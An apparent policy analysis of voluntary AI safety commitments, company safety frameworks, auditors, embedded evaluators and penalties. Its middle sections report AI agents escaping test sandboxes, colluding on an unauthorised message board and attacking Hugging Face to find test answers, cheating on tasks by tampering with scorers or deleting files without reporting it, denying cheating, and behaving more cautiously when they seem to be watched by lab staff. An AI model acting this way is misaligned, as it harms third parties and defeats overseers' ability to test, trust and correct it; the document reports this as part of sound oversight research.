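| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, five others between 37% and 47% | 45% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% | – |

The July 2023 signers scored 24 percentage points higher than the September signers. Six of the seven July signers belonged to the Frontier Model Forum by the end of 2024, and those six ranked in the top six. This roughly fits the argument from concentration, since the leading developers have the most to lose if the public turns against AI.

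Size and age don't explain the July signers' lead very well. Apple is far larger than OpenAI but came last, and IBM, which is over a century old, scored well below Anthropic, which was two when it signed. Extra time doesn't explain much either, because the July signers had only two months more than the September ones, though Apple had just five months in all. Signing early didn't guarantee a high score. Inflection did no better than the weakest September signers, after Microsoft had hired away most of its staff in 2024.

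A more likely explanation is that the commitments suited the leading developers' business. These companies build large general-purpose models and publish long technical reports about them, which earned them many of their points. Wang and colleagues point out that some commitments made little sense for other signers, such as guarding model weights at a company that hardly develops models. The gap in scores may therefore partly reflect that the leading developers had more to report.

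So the scores only weakly support the argument from concentration. Companies with more at stake in frontier AI published more evidence of safety work, but they might have done the same work without signing anything, and the study has no scores from before July 2023 for comparison.

Companies did well where keeping a promise helped them sell their products. All sixteen described what their models can do, but only five reported their safety evaluations. Only OpenAI and Anthropic red-teamed for every listed danger, and only they had an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government. The average score for labelling AI-generated sound and images was 92%, but half of the companies made no models that produce either, so they could earn those points without doing anything.

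Companies scored worst on protecting model weights from theft. Wang and colleagues report two different scores for Palantir, so the average is either 17% or 23%, and either ten or eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored 67%, Google and Amazon 33%, and Meta and Nvidia zero. Companies that have spent heavily on a model have a strong reason to prevent its theft, so many of them probably do more than they disclose. Describing security measures in detail could also help thieves. But at least five companies described some of their precautions, and the others could presumably have done so too.

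Wang and colleagues scored companies on what they published, so a zero may mean that a company did nothing or that it did the work without disclosing it. A point can also overstate what a company did. Meta earned one for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms makes it impossible to detect child sexual exploitation there. King and Lenox could check chemical companies' promises against their emissions, but Wang and colleagues had only the AI companies' own statements.

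### Who has published a safety framework

The promise companies made in Seoul in May 2024 is easier to check, because a company either has published a safety framework or it hasn't. METR compared three such policies in August 2024. By December 2025, when it updated *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, there were twelve, ten from the sixteen original signers and the other two from Nvidia and the AI start-up Magic. The six original signers missing from METR's list were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu. Some may have published a framework since, but the deadline was February 2025.

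All six companies that later signed the Accord were on the list. The largest developers seem to keep promises that are public, fairly undemanding and easy to check. Of the companies missing from the list, Zhipu matters most for safety because it publishes the weights of models only months behind the leaders.

The frameworks also differ widely in what they cover. Those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind include the danger that AI might automate AI research, while Meta's covers only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Cohere's concentrates on problems such as malware and discriminatory outputs. Yet each company can say that it has a framework, much as every member of Responsible Care could say that it belonged.

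Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes how little publishing a framework may change. Gallagher writes from the perspective of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies and openly criticizes them. xAI met the February 2025 deadline with a draft of mostly placeholders, and published a fuller version six months late. In it, xAI set an unusually clear limit, saying it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, an honesty test.

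One week later xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that scored 71.9%. The company said the limit didn't apply to a model built for coding. This is a weak excuse, because a coding model often acts on a computer with little supervision, and a dishonest one could do more damage there than in a conversation. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just under the limit.

### Promises that depend on rivals

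Several developers have reserved the right to do less if their rivals do less. OpenAI's April 2025 framework says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind warned in its February 2025 framework that its use of some measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Anthropic's policy had a comparable exception in a footnote.

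There is a reasonable argument for such clauses. If a criminal can already download a model that will help him break into a bank, OpenAI does little to protect banks by refusing to help him too. Its safeguards also annoy honest customers when they block requests by mistake.

But a clause of this kind lets the least careful developer lower the standard for everyone, even if that developer never signed the code. A company looking for a rival with weaker safeguards could often find one among the makers of open-weight models. Zhipu might well qualify, judging by the House chairs' description of its newest model. OpenAI's duty to announce any adjustment is valuable because outsiders would at least know that the standard had dropped.

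Anthropic had made a stricter promise than most. Its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause if a model reached a dangerous level of ability before the matching safeguards were ready. In February 2026 it released version 3.0 of the policy and, as Gallagher reports, dropped that commitment. In an essay that Felstead quoted in June, the company's Anthropic Institute wrote that Anthropic would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier also did so "in a verifiable manner".

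Under the old promise, a pause depended mainly on Anthropic's own tests and safeguards, but under the new wording it depends on OpenAI, Google and others, and on a way of checking them that nobody has built. The new wording is also a prediction of what Anthropic would do, and it appears in an essay, not in the company's policy.

Anthropic's staff have given two main reasons for the change. Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, told Time that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could force a ruinous slowdown. He doesn't believe this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments. The Anthropic Institute adds that a pause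 by one company would mainly change who leads, and that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up.

Karnofsky's point is a good argument against strict promises, but it is at least as good an argument against letting companies judge their own tests. If an outside body had decided when a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic's staff would have had much less to gain by persuading themselves that the model was still below it.

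Kaplan's reason is more awkward for defenders of the Accord. Only about five companies were close enough to the frontier to matter, and each could see what the others released, yet Anthropic concluded that it would lose too much by stopping alone. Its race to the top had partly worked. It published the first framework in September 2023, and eleven companies had followed by the end of 2025. But those companies were more willing to publish a framework than to stop development, and four of the twelve frameworks included no conditions for halting it.

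Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted this in July 2024. They argued that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because their investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate promises that cut into returns. In Anthropic's defence, it changed its policy openly instead of quietly ignoring it, and a weak promise that a company means to keep may be safer to rely on than a strict one made without that intention.

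The timing still looks bad. Shortly before California's law on safety frameworks took effect, Anthropic published a separate, much thinner document to comply with it and left its more detailed promises in the voluntary policy, where they were easier to drop two months later.

### Two disputed releases

It is easy to see when a company publicly changes a promise, but harder to tell whether it has broken one that remains on its website. Two disputes from February 2026 show this difficulty. In each, the Midas Project accused a company of breaking such a promise, and the company rejected the accusation.

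That month OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had classed as "High" for cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, the company's framework then required safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI wrote at the start of its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but on page 29 it acknowledged that the measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

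OpenAI answered that the framework was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for a model that could also work by itself for long periods, and that it had no robust way to test for that ability. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found no ambiguity in the passage.

Even if OpenAI is right about what it meant, its defence exposes a serious flaw in the framework, because a safeguard that depends on an ability the company can't reliably measure may never take effect. OpenAI also wrote the rule, interpreted it and released the model, and no independent body could decide before the release whether its interpretation was right.

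On February 12, Google released an updated version of "Deep Think", a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer before answering. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked for them, a Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later said that Google had also run further safety evaluations, and that the results supported the launch.

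Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro seven days later and published separate safety documentation for it. Gallagher takes this as a sign that Deep Think had already been running on the new model, and that for a week the public was using a model whose evaluations Google had not published.

This accusation is weaker than the one against OpenAI. Extra reasoning time can raise a score a lot without a new model, and the timing of the next release is only circumstantial evidence. If Google did run the additional evaluations before launch, it may have kept the literal terms of its promise. But a rise from 31% to 85% seems clearly material, and Google gave the public no way to check whether it had run them. Other signers of a voluntary code could not have checked either, unless Google chose to tell them more.

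### Models that got out of their tests

Safety promises matter because of the harm they prevent, so it would be better to judge developers by how their models behave. Some evidence of that behavior from the summer of 2026 was discouraging.

OpenAI was testing AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, on a set of hacking problems. Each agent was supposed to work alone and offline, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face that lasted several days. They were looking for the answers to the test. These details come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR employees and a contractor for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

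OpenAI had missed several warnings. Jackson and Ford (2026) point out in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board in late May. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, and OpenAI confirmed its involvement five days later.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On July 30 Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which describes how Claude models entered the systems of three outside organisations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in a partner's test environment had connected them to the internet.

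Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for that report but missed some others. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company came across these in August, while gathering material to share with METR, and found a fourth incident in them. The incident dated from January, so it had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

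Britain's AI Security Institute reported another incident on August 4. It had tested Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual safeguards against hacking switched off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that OpenAI's agents also took unauthorised actions online in the institute's tests.

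None of this clearly breached a voluntary code. The 2023 signers had promised to test their models' hacking abilities, and these models got out during such tests. But the companies had some warning that their models might behave badly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to two tendencies in the company's models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both tendencies in earlier reports on its models.

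Disclosure spread quickly, as peer pressure among a few close rivals should make it do, and this gives self-policing some support. Anthropic published its three incidents nine days after OpenAI's announcement and urged other developers to search their own records. But outsiders did much of the detecting. Hugging Face announced the attack on itself, the British institute ran the tests of Mythos 5, and Anthropic found its fourth incident only because it was preparing to show its records to METR.

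The number of incidents a company discloses is also a poor guide to its safety. Anthropic reported four after an enormous search, and a developer that never looked would have reported none. If customers and journalists punish whichever company reports the most, companies will have good reason to stop looking.

### How often the signers' models cheat

A standard test avoids this problem because the same outsider examines every company's models. On December 1, 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan launched *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using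 and finished without reporting the deletion.

Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 such scenarios, repeating each variant five times. The figures below are the average share of runs in which the agent cheated. All four developers in the table signed the Accord (SpaceX signed as xAI).

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
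| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table may be due to chance. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, also scored 4.1%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. But chance can't explain the gap between 0.8% and 50.9%. Google's own models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so even knowing which company made a model helps fairly little in predicting how often it cheats.

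The ranking of developers also changes with the test. Some of Google's newest models were among the best at resisting hidden instructions that an attacker plants in a web page or document. On the same test, attackers succeeded against one model from Nvidia, another signer, 94.3% of the time within 15 attempts. The gaps between the leaders are smaller on the dangers that developers' frameworks mention most often. A single attempt to get help with biological weapons got past the safeguards of GPT-6.2 Astra 2.9% of the time and those of Gemini 4 Neon 6.2% of the time.

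Gray Swan is only partly independent of the industry. It pays for its public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private tests to AI developers and is working with Nvidia on new ones. Still, a public ranking from a body that can judge each firm is close to what King and Lenox recommended for the chemical industry. The ranking could also help Anthropic's race to the top, because a company choosing an agent can now see that one developer's model cheats sixty times as often as another's.

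The cheating rates can't show whether the Accord has had any effect. The companies signed it on September 29, and Gray Swan dates its reports on the newest models in the table to mid-November. Seven weeks is very little time to change how a company trains a model. The Accord's first deadline, for hiring auditors and forming internal teams, is not until December 31. The signers also promised controls and audits, not a maximum rate of cheating, so SpaceX could be keeping the Accord with a model that cheats half the time.

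There is no good baseline either. Constantin (2026) reported in July, in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, that all five models in a British government test had cheated on hacking tasks and that most would not admit it when asked. But that was a different test, so a lower rate on Gray Swan's scenarios would not mean the models had improved.

There is also no good comparison group of non-signers. The four open-weight models that Gray Swan tested cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs, more often than the best signers' models and less often than the worst. But these models differ from the closed ones in many other ways, and an open-weight model may still come from a signer, since Nvidia signed the Accord and publishes model weights too.

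Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that developers can't train on them. It could therefore run the same scenarios on next year's models and see whether the signers improve faster than companies that didn't sign, such as Amazon. Even if they did, it would be hard to tell whether the Accord was the reason. Anthropic's rate had already fallen from 14.1% with Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% with Opus 5.5, and any developer that sells agents to businesses has a commercial reason to stop them from deleting other people's files.

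## Which inspections and penalties could hold AI developers to a code?

A penalty deters a company from breaking a promise only if the chance of detection, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds what the company gains by breaking it. The economist Gary Becker applied this reasoning to crime in 1968, and it works equally well for an AI developer that skips a safety test. If *p* is the chance of detection, *F* the penalty and *G* the gain, deterrence requires:

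*p* × *F* > *G*

Suppose a developer can gain $200 million by skipping its promised tests and releasing a model a month early. A company with $65 billion in annual sales, about Anthropic's rate in August 2026, takes in $5.4 billion a month, so the new model would only have to raise that month's sales by about 4% to bring in $200 million. If the developer has a one in five chance of getting caught, the penalty must be more than $1 billion to outweigh the expected gain. If better inspection raises that chance to four in five, a penalty above $250 million is enough.

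Better inspection is often more practical than a bigger penalty, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Trout lists this problem, which lawyers call being "judgment-proof", among the reasons the threat of damages may not make AI developers careful enough. He also suspects that the founders of young companies are overconfident. A founder who feels sure nobody will find out acts as if *p* were close to zero, however large the fine is.

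### What the largest fines would deter

California's Senate Bill 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The table applies these limits to the $200 million gain.

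| Law | Largest fine for one violation | Chance of detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | Even certain detection is not enough |
| RAISE Act | $3 million | Even certain detection is not enough |
| EU AI Act, developer with sales of $10 billion | $300 million | 67% |
| EU AI Act, developer with sales of $65 billion | $1.95 billion | 10% |

If the chance of detection were one in five, California would have to prove more than 1,000 separate violations before its fines outweighed the developer's gain. The state laws may still deter offences that bring a developer little gain, such as failing to publish a document. A lawsuit by the state could also cost a developer far more in lost customers than in fines.

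The European limit on fines is large enough to matter, but it depends on turnover in the previous financial year. A developer whose sales jump from $10 billion to $65 billion in a year therefore faces the smaller limit in the table just when it has the most to gain from an early release. Regulators also seldom impose the maximum fine.

### Who can look inside

Four kinds of people could detect a broken promise. They differ in what they can see, who pays them and whether they may publish what they find.

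| Inspector | What they can see | Who pays | May they publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors under the Accord | Whatever the developer agrees to show | The developer | The Accord doesn't require it |
| Evaluators inside Anthropic | Internal tools, documents and staff | Varies; METR has historically refused fees from developers but accepted free computing | Yes, but Anthropic can redact |
| Government testers | Mostly the model, by agreement with the developer | Taxpayers | Yes, if the government chooses |
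| Whistleblowers | Whatever their jobs let them see | Nobody | The law protects reports to officials better than reports to the press |

Almost anybody could be an auditor under the Accord. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that it doesn't define who is qualified, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. One developer might hire a firm that helped to design the controls it audits. Another might limit the audit to cybersecurity, and a customer who saw only the favourable verdict would not know that the auditors had not considered biological weapons. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits, so stricter rules about auditors would probably bring it business, but she is right about the gap. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, also objects that the companies can define the scope of their own oversight.

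Even an excellent audit might not be seen by anyone outside the company's board. Görgen (2026) notes in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* that the Accord names no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions. The company also decides whether to renew the auditor's contract.

The outside evaluators that Amodei promised in September are meant to be harder to ignore. He wants them to check whether a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives a good reason for this wider access. Outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release, but the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development. A model can also do harm inside the company before anyone else uses it. Apollo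 is becoming an embedded evaluator, so it has a stake in the idea.

Anthropic began the arrangement in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work, and that the company was also using SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. According to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in narrow categories, such as customer data and legal advice. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

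METR soon used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risks from the company's models in mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. An auditor that wanted its contract renewed might have left out that second finding. Karnofsky said Anthropic's staff felt pressure to make this kind of judgment in the company's favour.

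Anthropic redacted more of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) than the October announcement might suggest. It had the right to remove any information that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that this evidence could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the important evidence it could not discuss. Readers therefore know what kind of evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's reading of it, and METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

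The more a company's research secrets are worth to its competitors, the less it can show the public. But an embedded evaluator who has seen those secrets can still tell the other developers whether the company is keeping its commitments, so embedded evaluators are more useful for a joint code than published reports alone.

Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. But a bank can't dismiss its supervisors, while Anthropic invited METR in and could presumably end the arrangement. METR does have more freedom to disclose its findings, since American bank supervisors generally keep theirs confidential. Even supervisors with legal powers can fail to use them in time. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors when it collapsed in 2023.

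Some auditors doubt that people who work inside a company can stay independent of it. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, worries about evaluators who join the staff for drinks on Fridays and then have to criticise their friends. The lawyer Lilian Edwards calls the setup "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But Chiodo also argues that auditors need access to people more than to documents, because a million files are as useless to them as none. Both of his points seem right, and they are hard to reconcile. Rotating evaluators between companies would help if there were enough of them, but Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, and such people are scarce.

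Models may also complicate inspections by behaving differently depending on who seems to be using them. Krywko reports that Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The models were somewhat more cautious with people who seemed to work at AI labs. The effects were small on average, but an evaluator who appears to work at a lab may see slightly more cautious behaviour than the public does.

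Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow Anthropic. On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, and said these met its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds that claim plausible and praises the choice of assessors, but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's own promise of employee-level access. A vague joint code can thus let a company point to an easier promise when it has not kept a harder one. Huamani and Chan reported that Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution had warned in September that such audits would be "company-controlled" until the companies settled and published the terms.

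Government testers have no contract with developers to lose, so they are freer to report unwelcome findings. Britain's AI Security Institute reported the unauthorised actions of Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic might have preferred to announce itself. But the institute mostly examines models, not the companies that make them, and it relies on developers to grant access voluntarily. An American executive order of June 2026 also called for a voluntary framework, under which officials would get access to top models up to 30 days before release. That may be enough time to find out whether a model can help a hacker, but it is too late if agents have already been misbehaving inside the company for months.

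Employees are in the best position to notice a skipped test. If 50 people know about it, and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one will is 39%. The penalty needed to deter a $200 million gain then falls from $1 billion to about $500 million. SB 53 protects staff who work on severe risks when they report dangers or violations to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. The law offers no reward, whereas the Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases. The same share of a $1 million fine would hardly persuade a well-paid AI researcher to risk her career.

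### Who can make a breach expensive

The other signers of a code have the clearest interest in punishing a developer that breaks it, but they have few lawful ways to do so because antitrust law makes a joint boycott legally risky. Each signer could, on its own, criticise the developer publicly or stop sharing research with it, but neither step is likely to cost a large developer $1 billion.

Customers can put more pressure on developers if they know which ones break the code. A bank might refuse to buy an AI agent without a certificate, just as Ford required certificates for its suppliers' factories. Desai describes an audit that could make this easier, which the American accountants' institute offers with AIUC, a company that insures AI. It combines a standard check of a company's controls with technical tests of its agents, repeated every quarter. But customers mostly care about harm to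 themselves, so a bank is more likely to drop an agent that deletes its files than one whose developer didn't test whether it would help someone make a pathogen.

Insurance could cover some of the dangers that customers overlook. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster that would cost its insurer $10 billion. A fair annual premium is $100 million. If better security halves the risk, the premium falls to $50 million, so the developer saves money as long as the security costs less than $50 million a year. The insurer has to judge the risk well and charge for it, but doesn't have to catch the developer breaking a promise.

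Insurance can also make a company more careless, because someone else pays for its accidents. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when insurers do enough to offset this carelessness. They can inspect the company, make it pay part of each loss, require certain precautions, or refuse to pay after gross negligence. Critics have documented insurers that instead cut prices to win customers and encouraged those customers to comply only on paper or hide information.

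Trout thinks insurance is most promising for catastrophes that harm people who never bought the product, and that the government would have to make this insurance compulsory. He would prefer one specialised insurer for the few leading developers, ideally a mutual that they own together, to cover disasters that ordinary policies exclude. With a single insurer, a developer couldn't shop around for one that scrutinised it less. He would forbid developers to use a "pure captive", an insurer owned by the only company it insures. Concentration helps here, because a few developers can form a mutual, as the nuclear utilities did, more easily than hundreds could. But there is little data on AI catastrophes, so the premiums would be largely guesswork. Trout works for AIUC, though it did not fund the research.

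The companies that supply computing power have the most direct control. A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer is using, so it could notice a large training run during a promised pause and cut the customer off. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews earlier proposals of this kind and assesses 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI models while people are using them. It finds that 15 of them rest on technology already in commercial use, but that the methods are dependable only when whoever runs the model cooperates and its users have limited skill. They also miss open-weight models that people run on their own machines.

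The suppliers also don't have much reason to be strict. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns a large one in OpenAI, so cutting off a customer would hurt their own investment. Google, Meta and SpaceX run their own data centres, so a cloud provider couldn't cut them off, though they still need chips. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor quoted by Huamani and Chan, suggests that governments could instead limit developers' access to the electricity and water their data centres need. Such limits would apply to every large developer in a country, including those that own their chips.

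### A model in which voluntary promises work

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) offers the most direct theoretical support for a voluntary code with penalties. It models a short race between two developers. A safe developer pays for precautions and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer skips them and moves at a faster speed, *s*, but risks a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. The first to finish takes a large prize, and the two share it if they finish together.

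The table shows what a developer can expect to earn if the unsafe speed is 1.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. A safe developer that wins alone gets a prize of 1, and, as in the model, winning sooner is worth proportionately more. The table leaves out the small costs of precautions and the income earned before anyone wins.

| Developer's choice | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
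| Safe | 0.50 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 0.75 | 0.375 |

Han and colleagues find that when the chance of disaster is between 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*), here 33% to 78%, each developer does better by being unsafe whatever its rival does, even though both would earn more if both were safe. Above that range, safe behaviour spreads without help. Below it, the developers are jointly better off taking the risk, so a rule that punished every unsafe developer would leave them poorer.

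Han and colleagues then let developers promise, before the race starts, to act safely. The promise takes effect only if both make it. A developer that refuses may take risks without punishment, but if one promises and then cheats, the other developer or an outside institution can slow it down as a penalty. A developer that punishes its rival also slows itself down. In the main examples, the penalty cuts a cheater's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, so the cheater falls behind an honest rival that keeps its full speed.

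The model tracks which behaviour spreads among 100 developers, who tend to copy whoever earns most and occasionally try something else at random. Some promise and keep their word, some promise and cheat, and others refuse to promise. With penalties for cheats, voluntary promises led to good outcomes at every level of risk, and they worked better in the range of conflict than punishment without promises. They also left developers free to take risks where that benefited both.

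The feature most relevant to the Accord is that the promise is conditional. In the model, a developer willing to commit typically returns to unsafe behaviour if its rival won't sign. Anthropic has similarly said it would expect to pause if others verifiably did, and the model's result suggests that such a condition need not be a mere excuse.

But the model leaves out the hardest problem, which is detecting cheating. A developer that has kept its promise sees at once when the other has cheated, so the chance of detection is effectively 100%. The model also assumes a severe penalty that somebody can always impose. It counts only what the developers earn, so its "good outcomes" at low risk don't include any harm to the public. There are about six real developers, too few for good behaviour to spread by imitation as it does among a hundred. The result supports a code with both inspectors and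 penalties, but the Accord has so far promised only inspectors.

### Where a promise becomes a legal duty

A government can make a voluntary promise binding without writing new safety rules. The Federal Trade Commission can treat a company's broken public promise as deception. In 2011 it accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises, and Facebook settled by accepting a legal order. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order, well above the $1 billion in the example.

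The same approach could work for AI safety. According to Stan, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson is a vice chair of the task force that agreed the Accord's deadlines with the companies. But the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception, and it would have to show that the promise mattered to consumers. The companies could also dispute what they promised, since by Mascellino's account the Accord lists what they "should" do.

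Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to follow its own safety framework breaks the law. The RAISE Act takes a similar approach. It creates a state office to oversee developers and requires them to report serious incidents within 72 hours.

A law that enforces only what companies choose to promise can weaken those promises, because a company that promises less can be penalized for less. Anthropic's thin compliance document, which left its stricter promises in a separate voluntary policy, shows how a company can respond.

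The law could set the goal and let companies work out how to meet it. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that governments first require developers to follow broad principles, under close oversight by regulators and third parties, and add more specific rules as they learn. Detailed rules are easier to enforce, but they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. The recommendation assumes that developers know most about safety practices but have incentives that differ from the public's, and that regulators can judge a company's methods better than they can prescribe them. It would work poorly if regulators were too inexperienced to tell good methods from bad ones, so Schuett and colleagues call for building up expertise urgently.

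The European Union has come closest to backing a code with inspections and penalties. Its AI Act sets broad duties for developers of the most capable models, and a voluntary code of practice describes one way to meet them. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show this in some other way. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to demand documents, test models itself, impose fines and order a company to withdraw a model from the European market.

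The signers of the European code in 2025 included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, although Amazon and Microsoft stayed out of the Accord. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Nvidia wasn't on the list. Meta, which joined the Accord, refused to sign the code, arguing that it went beyond the law. Meta's refusal matters much less in Europe than a refusal would in America, because the Act applies to companies whether or not they sign.

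### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

The American government has shown it can take a frontier model off the market. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on July 1. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement, but an October analysis in Lawfare described the result as a licensing system in practice.

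A defender of voluntary codes may see this as the outside enforcer that the chemical industry's code lacked. A developer with $65 billion in annual sales would lose $1.1 billion if its sales fell by a third for those nineteen days. That loss would be enough to deter it from seeking the $200 million gain, even with a one in five chance of detection. The government did not need a court to find a thousand violations first, and any developer that signed the Accord in September knew that the government could do the same to it.

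Critics can reply that the withdrawal did not enforce a code. The Accord did not yet exist, and the Commerce Department's power comes from export law, not from the companies' safety promises. This matters because a penalty deters cheating only to the extent that cheating makes the penalty more likely. Suppose the government would withdraw the models of 20% of companies that break the code and 15% of those that keep it. Cheating then raises the risk by only five percentage points, so the penalty must exceed $4 billion to deter the same $200 million gain. If the government withdrew models equally often from both groups, no penalty would be large enough to deter cheating.

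The critics have the better argument for now. The episode proved that the government can punish a developer, whereas most voluntary codes have no proven penalty. But it gave other developers little idea of how to avoid the same treatment, and a company that fears arbitrary punishment may spend more effort on pleasing officials than on testing its models. The government could fix much of this by publishing the conditions under which it would withdraw a model and letting the company appeal.

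### Amodei's case for binding rules

In the same month, Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic had to withdraw its models, called for the government to have such a power, within limits. Anthropic had earlier supported laws that mainly require openness, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. But in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that the dangers are now clear enough for stricter rules, modeled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which must certify a new type of aircraft before an airline can fly it.

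Under Amodei's proposal, a qualified third party would have to test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other dangers worse. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's release or reverse it. The testers could be officials or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Amodei would limit the government's power to those four dangers and add protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. These limits address the main complaint about the June withdrawal, at least on paper.

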